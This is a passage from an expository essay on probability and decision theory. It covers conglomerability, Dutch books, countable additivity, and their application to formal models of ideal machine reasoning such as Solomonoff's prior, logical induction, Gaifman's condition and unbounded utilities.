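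Stewart and Nielsen reply that the principle is stricter than conglomerability in any countable partition whose cells have positive probability, so it will not persuade people who already accept failures of conglomerability. In their example, a fair coin chooses between the coin lottery and a second lottery that is merely finitely additive. Given the number n, the probability of the coin lottery is 1/2 + 1/2ⁿ, which is 1 for the number 1, 0.75 for 2 and 0.625 for 3. These values approach the overall probability of 1/2 but never reach it. They prove that every event satisfies conglomerability in this partition, although the comparative principle fails.

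The agent in this example still knows that its credence in the coin lottery will rise. Dubins's method of averaging gives its later credence an expected value of about 0.68. A bookmaker who trades contracts with fractional payouts as well as tickets on events can gain the difference, about 0.18, for certain. As in the example from Berti and colleagues, conglomerability for events alone does not prevent a sure loss.

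Stewart and Nielsen's other objection is that the comparative principle does not explain why conglomerability should be required only in countable partitions, because requiring the principle in all partitions is equivalent to requiring conglomerability in all countable ones.

Conditional bets make this question harder for Easwaran. The bonuses his agents demand protect uniform distributions from books of uncountably many simple bets. In their 2023 reply, Seidenfeld and colleagues point out that only one bet in a book of conditional bets takes effect, so the bookmaker pays only one bonus. Gretel values each of her bets at 33 cents and still loses a dollar. Easwaran can avoid this result by adopting Kolmogorov's theory, which he favours. Seidenfeld and colleagues object that this begs the question, since Kolmogorov's conditional distributions are defined only for countably additive probabilities.

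They also argue that countable additivity restricts which events an agent can have credences about. Suppose there are uncountably many possibilities, of the smallest uncountable size, and each has credence 0. In 1930 Stanisław Ulam showed how to arrange sets of these possibilities in a table with uncountably many rows and countably many columns. The sets in a column never overlap, and the sets in a row cover all but countably many possibilities. With countable additivity, every row must contain a set with positive credence. Since there are only countably many columns, some column must contain uncountably many of these sets. They don't overlap, so finitely many of them would have a total credence above 1. So a countably additive agent must leave some sets in the table without a credence. An agent whose credences are only finitely additive can have a credence about every set.

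Arntzenius and colleagues would tolerate failures in partitions of every size. They think the most promising way to exclude the remaining failures is to ban credences conditional on null events, but they reject the ban because it would give up too much. Kolmogorov's theory is a third option. Gretel can use it to work out what to believe when she learns which line the dart hit, provided that she specifies what else she could have learned.

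Stewart and Nielsen cite Rescorla as someone who finds conglomerability compelling in general. The intuition behind it does not depend on how many cells the partition has. If every possible barometer reading would make an agent confident of rain, it does not seem to matter whether the readings are whole numbers or points on a continuous scale. For someone who shares this intuition, the dartboard example is a reason to adopt Kolmogorov's theory and accept its odd results about lines and points.

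The limits of measurement also give a practical reason to treat countable partitions differently from uncountable ones. Rescorla acknowledges that people and instruments rarely, if ever, measure a continuous quantity with infinite precision. Someone who measures the dart's position to the nearest tenth of a millimetre is using a finite partition, in which even finite additivity guarantees conglomerability. Rescorla defends studying exact measurements as a useful idealisation, on which fields such as statistics and robotics rely. But Dubins's example needs no such idealisation, because anyone can read a whole number on a screen exactly, however long it is. A countably additive agent is therefore safe with any evidence it could write down in full, even if it is not conglomerable in uncountable partitions.

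## Artificial reasoners with infinitely many hypotheses

Some of the same problems arise in two formal models of ideal machine reasoning. One is Ray Solomonoff's theory from the 1960s, which predicts a sequence of bits by weighing every program that could have produced it. The other is logical induction, which assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. The papers on these models do not try a Dutch book against any working AI system.

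### The universal prior and its missing mass

Solomonoff's prior, M(x), is the probability that a universal computer, one that can run any program, produces output beginning with the string x when fed random bits. A particular 10-bit program comes up with probability 1/2¹⁰, or 1/1,024, and a particular 20-bit program with probability about one in a million. Since no complete program is the beginning of another, the probabilities of all such programs add up to at most 1. Infinitely many hypotheses have positive weight, but shorter ones have more, so the prior cannot give all integers equal weight.

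Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) note in *Logical Induction* that this prior gives every computable sequence a positive probability and predicts as well as any computable method, apart from a limited total error. Its main drawback is that no program can compute it exactly.

The credences are also not additive. M(x0) and M(x1) are the credences that the sequence begins with x followed by 0 and with x followed by 1. Some programs print x and then run forever without printing anything more. They contribute to M(x) but not to M(x0) or M(x1), so M(x) is larger than M(x0) + M(x1).

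Suppose M(x) is 0.5, M(x0) is 0.3 and M(x1) is 0.1, and another bit always arrives. A bookmaker sells the agent a ticket on x for 0.5 and buys tickets on x0 and x1 from it for 0.4 in total. If the sequence begins with x, the agent collects 1 on the first ticket and pays 1 on one of the others. If it doesn't, no ticket pays. The agent loses 0.1 either way. The credences violate finite additivity, so three tickets are enough to guarantee a loss, and the credences fail even de Finetti's test.

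The loss is no longer certain if the sequence can end. If it ends after x, the agent collects 1 on the first ticket, pays nothing on the others, and gains 0.9 overall. The missing 0.1 is the agent's credence that the sequence ends after x. Once we count finite sequences among the possibilities, M is an ordinary countably additive probability.

An agent that is sure the sequence never ends can normalise its credences instead. Starting from the first bit, it divides the probability of each string between its two continuations in proportion to their original values. In the example, x0 gets 0.375 and x1 gets 0.125. These add up to the probability of x, 0.5, so the Dutch book fails.

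Another way to normalise is to condition on the sequence never ending, which can give different predictions. Suppose half the weight on x0 comes from programs that stop printing at some later point, and none of the weight on x1 comes from such programs. Conditioning leaves x0 with weight 0.15 and x1 with 0.1, so the next bit is 0 with probability 0.6. The step-by-step method gives 0.75, and a bookmaker can't exploit either answer.

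Even an agent that does not normalise can lose only a limited amount to this kind of book. After x, its conditional prices for 0 and 1 are 0.6 and 0.2, so a bookmaker who buys both tickets pays 0.8 and collects 1. Suppose he buys both tickets after every bit of a sequence generated by a 100-bit program. If the agent's price for the bit that arrives is q, his profit at that step is at most 1 − q, which is at most −ln q. These limits add up to −ln of the product of the prices, and that product is the agent's initial credence in the bits so far, which is at least 1/2¹⁰⁰. His total profit is therefore at most 100 × ln 2, or about 69, however long he continues.

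### Can a program think the lottery is fair?

Lopez-Wild (*Computable Bayesian Epistemology*, 2026) argues that agents no more powerful than a computer should have countably additive credences because they cannot have coherent credences of any other kind. Lopez-Wild considers a program that receives a set of integers as an endless list of which integers are in the set and which are not. The program must estimate the set's probability in the fair lottery to within, say, 1/4.

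If the set contains every integer, the program must give an answer close to 1 after reading finitely many facts. Suppose those facts are that the set contains the numbers 1 to m. The set {1, …, m} could produce the same initial facts, so the program would give the same answer for it, but the correct probability for that set is 0.

This theorem depends on how the program receives its sets. A program that works with finite descriptions can have merely finitely additive credences. Given "the multiples of 3, except 6", it can ignore the exception and answer 1/3. The same method works for any set defined by remainders on division, with finitely many numbers added or removed. These sets are closed under "and", "or" and "not". The program gives each integer probability 0 and the set of all integers probability 1, so a bookmaker can use the countable book against it. Lopez-Wild's conclusion that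 no computer program can calculate such a probability is therefore too broad.

### The logical induction criterion

De Finetti's test is also unrealistic for machines that reason about mathematics. If a distant digit of π is 7, this follows from the axioms of arithmetic, so an agent certain of the axioms must also be certain of the digit to pass the test. Anyone who has calculated the digit can make a sure profit by betting against an agent that has not.

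Garrabrant and colleagues replace this test with a weaker one. Each day, the reasoner posts a price for every sentence in a formal language, and a separate process adds newly proved theorems to a list. A trader is a program that takes the prices as input and outputs how much of each sentence to buy or sell. These amounts must vary continuously with the prices, and the trader's running time on day n must be at most polynomial in n.

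We judge a trader on day n by calculating the net value of its trades under every assignment of true and false that is still possible. An assignment is possible if it respects "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with the theorems proved so far. The trader exploits the reasoner if these values, taken over all days and all possible assignments, have a lower bound but no upper bound. A logical inductor is a reasoner that no efficient trader can exploit. Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm for one, but it is far too slow for practical use.

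Suppose a sequence of theorems is easy to list but hard to prove, and on day n the reasoner prices the nth theorem at 0.90. A trader can buy one ticket, wait for the proof, and then buy another. It gains 0.10 each time and never has more than 0.90 at risk, so its profit grows without limit. If it instead bought a ticket every day while the proofs took ever longer, unsettled tickets could accumulate and its possible losses would have no limit.

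A logical inductor's price for the nth theorem on day n must therefore approach 1 as n grows, even if the proofs come much later. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) calls this result provability induction.

Freedman's rule for infinite packages of bets gives different results from the logical induction criterion because it limits both gains and losses, while the criterion limits only the trader's losses and requires its gains to be unlimited.

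| Package | Freedman's rule | Logical induction criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets on a statement and its negation at 0.51 each, once | counts | does not count, because the trader gains only 0.02 |
| The same trade every day for ever | does not count, because the total has no limit | counts |
| The countable book against the number machine's owner | counts | does not count, because the trader gains only 0.60 |
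| McGee's book | does not count | does not count, because the trader's possible losses have no limit |

A logical inductor can lose money to a simple Dutch book on each of the first million days, because the logical induction criterion requires only that no trader with limited losses can keep increasing its profit without limit.

### Gaifman's condition

In 1964 the logician Haim Gaifman proposed that the probability of all numbers having a property F should equal the limit, as n grows, of the probability that the first n numbers have it. A reasoner that violates this rule can be exploited with the countable book.

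Suppose an agent's credence that the first n numbers all have F falls towards 0.5 as n grows, but its credence that every number has F is 0.3, so its credence that some number lacks F is 0.7. Its credences that n is the first number to lack F add up to 0.5 over all n. A bookmaker sells the agent a ticket on "some number lacks F" for 0.7 and buys from it a ticket on each "n is the first number to lack F" for a total of 0.5. As with the number machine, the payouts cancel and the agent loses the difference, 0.2.

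Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, state that Gaifman's condition follows from finite additivity if the language is only about the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. The fair lottery is a counterexample. For every n, the first n numbers all lose with probability 1, but the probability that every number loses is 0. Their proof relies on a lemma that finitely additive credences about sentences in such a language always extend to a countably additive probability, but that lemma is false here.

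An agent that reasons only from axioms may violate Gaifman's condition without facing a sure loss. The standard axioms for arithmetic, Peano arithmetic, also hold in structures with extra "nonstandard" numbers larger than every ordinary number. In some of these structures, every ordinary number has F but a nonstandard one lacks it. The agent's ticket on "some number lacks F" would then pay 1, and none of the tickets it sold would pay, so it would gain 0.8. The missing 0.2 is the agent's credence in such structures, just as the universal prior's missing 0.1 was a credence that the sequence would end.

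*Inductive Coherence* (2016) cites Gaifman's theorem that coherent credences about sentences are equivalent to a weighted mixture of complete, consistent theories. Mercier and colleagues prove that the corresponding probability over structures is countably additive. An agent can therefore violate Gaifman's condition and still be countably additive over all the possibilities its axioms allow.

This is also why a trader can't use the book to exploit a logical inductor. Suppose every ordinary number has F but the axioms do not prove that all numbers do. The trader gains 0.2 in ordinary structures but loses 0.8 in a nonstandard one, and no proof will rule out the nonstandard case. Larger bets increase the possible loss along with the possible gain.

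### What computable reasoners can achieve

Mercier and colleagues show that no computer can satisfy Gaifman's condition. For example, if every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, the axioms prove each instance, so the first n instances together have probability 1 for every n. Gaifman's condition then gives the whole claim probability 1, whether or not it has a proof. If the claim is false, a counterexample refutes it, so it has probability 0.

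They extend this reasoning step by step to sentences with more layers of "for all" and "there is", which shows that every true sentence of arithmetic must have probability 1 and every false one probability 0. Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic can define arithmetical truth, so no computer can calculate these probabilities, or even produce a series of estimates that converges to each of them.

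A computer can approach coherent probabilities in the limit if they don't have to satisfy Gaifman's condition. Mercier and colleagues take the sentences in order and accept each one unless it contradicts the axioms and the sentences already accepted. A computer can accept a sentence provisionally and revise its list if it finds a contradiction. Its verdict on each sentence eventually stops changing, but it cannot determine at any stage how accurate its current verdicts are. Mercier and colleagues mix several such lists to produce probabilities between 0 and 1. They also prove that no program can calculate coherent probabilities for arithmetic exactly.

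A reasoner could instead apply Gaifman's condition only to simple generalisations, which have the form "every n has F", where a computer can check each instance. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New report* (2014) announces a proof by Will Sawin and Abram Demski that a computable reasoner whose probabilities approach 1 for every true simple generalisation must end up with very low probabilities for some slightly more complex truths. These have the form "for every n there is an m such that…". An example of this form is "for every n there is a prime larger than n".

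1. Suppose such a statement is false. Then for some n there is no suitable m.
2. "No m is suitable for this n" is a true simple generalisation, so its probability approaches 1. The probability of the original statement therefore approaches 0.
3. Suppose every true statement of this form had a limiting probability of at least 0.01. A computer could then distinguish the true ones from the false ones in the limit, by checking whether its current estimate was above 0.005.
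4. Logicians have proved that no computer can do this, so some true statements must have limiting probabilities below 0.01. The same argument works for any other positive threshold.

*Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (2012) extends Gaifman's condition to a language that can also describe functions. Under the extended condition, the probability that two functions are equal is the limit of the probability that they agree on larger and larger finite sets of inputs. Garrabrant and colleagues consider the resulting distribution desirable but note that no computer can approximate it. They drop Gaifman's condition in their own algorithm to keep it computable.

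### Choosing which theorems to show

Someone who controls which proofs a reasoner sees can also mislead it. Suppose a reasoner has credence 0.5 in each of two independent statements, A and B, and sees a proof that A implies B. The proof rules out the case where A is true and B is false, which leaves three equally likely cases. A is true in only one of them, so the reasoner's credence in A falls to 1/3. A proof that A implies a third independent statement, also with credence 0.5, lowers it to 1/5, and after ten proofs of this kind it is 1/1,025.

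*All Mathematicians are Trollable* uses such theorems to show how someone could push a computable reasoner's probability for a statement arbitrarily far. The reasoner itself gives only a 1/1,024 chance that all ten implications hold if A is true. This agrees with the limit on misleading evidence for countably additive agents. But the implications are mathematical facts, and a person who knows more mathematics than the reasoner can search for ones that mislead it.

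*An Untrollable Mathematician* describes a prior that prevents this. The reasoner treats each newly proved sentence as a random draw from a distribution that gives every sentence some weight. Until a sentence is proved or refuted, it could be the next one drawn, so its probability never falls below its weight. Its probability also can't rise above 1 minus the weight of its negation. The order of the proofs doesn't affect these limits. But the protection is weak for a complicated sentence, whose weight may be only one in a billion.

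### Unbounded utilities

A reasoner with countably additive credences can still have inconsistent preferences if there is no limit on how much it can value an outcome. The AI researcher Paul Christiano showed this with infinite mixtures, which are lotteries whose prizes may themselves be lotteries.

Suppose a reasoner has a ticket for prizes worth 0, 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16, 1/32 and so on. It may exchange whatever prize it wins for a coin toss between 0 and the next prize up. It always prefers to exchange. For example, if it wins 1, it prefers a half chance of 3, which is worth 1.5.

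Yet the exchange leaves every probability unchanged. The chance of winning 0 remains 1/2. The new chance of winning 1 is half the old chance of winning 0, or 1/4, the new chance of winning 3 is half the old chance of winning 1, or 1/8, and so on. If improving every possible prize improves a lottery, the reasoner must prefer this ticket to itself. A bookmaker could charge 0.40 for the exchange whatever the prize, leaving the reasoner with the same chances as before and 0.40 less.

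The conflict is worse if outcomes can be arbitrarily bad as well as arbitrarily good. Suppose the payoffs 1, −3, 9, −27, … have probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16, … respectively. They contribute 0.5, −0.75, 1.125, −1.6875, … to the expected value.

- If we pair 1 with −3, 9 with −27, and so on, every pair has a negative expected value, so the lottery seems worse than nothing.
- If we leave 1 alone and pair −3 with 9, −27 with 81, and so on, every group has a positive expected value, so the lottery seems better than nothing.

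As in Lévy's example of two fair lotteries, the answer depends on the partition, although here the probabilities are countably additive.

Christiano considers bounded utilities the easiest solution. For someone committed to unbounded utilities, he suggests no longer using probabilities to represent uncertainty in decisions.

Critics reply that unbounded utilities cause trouble only when they are not integrable, that is, when the sizes of the contributions to the expected value add up to infinity. Suppose the prizes are 1, 3, 9 and so on, with probabilities 3/4, 3/16, 3/64 and so on. The expected value is 3. Exchanging each prize for a coin toss between 0 and the next prize raises it to 4.5, so the new lottery really is better.

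If an agent mixes finitely many lotteries of this kind, or learns that an event with positive probability has occurred, its expected values stay finite. But a mixture of infinitely many may have an infinite expected value, so the critics must reject Christiano's assumption that the agent has preferences over every infinite mixture. Christiano objects that a realistic agent should give some positive probability to facing a lottery with an infinite expected value. Any such probability, however small, makes the expected value of every option infinite.

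An agent that uses the universal prior and has a computable but unbounded utility cannot use the critics' solution. For each n, some program searches for an outcome worth at least n² and prints a description of it. Specifying n takes about 2 log₂ n bits, so the program's weight is at least c/n² for some fixed positive c. Each of these programs therefore contributes at least c to the expected value, and the sum of their contributions is infinite.

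To keep unbounded utilities, the agent would have to give less weight to hypotheses with very high stakes, even when short programs describe them. Christiano accepts that an agent may think its own decision is unlikely to affect an enormous number of people. But he doubts that the same reasoning makes an enormous universe unlikely, because such a universe could contain that many people making ordinary decisions.
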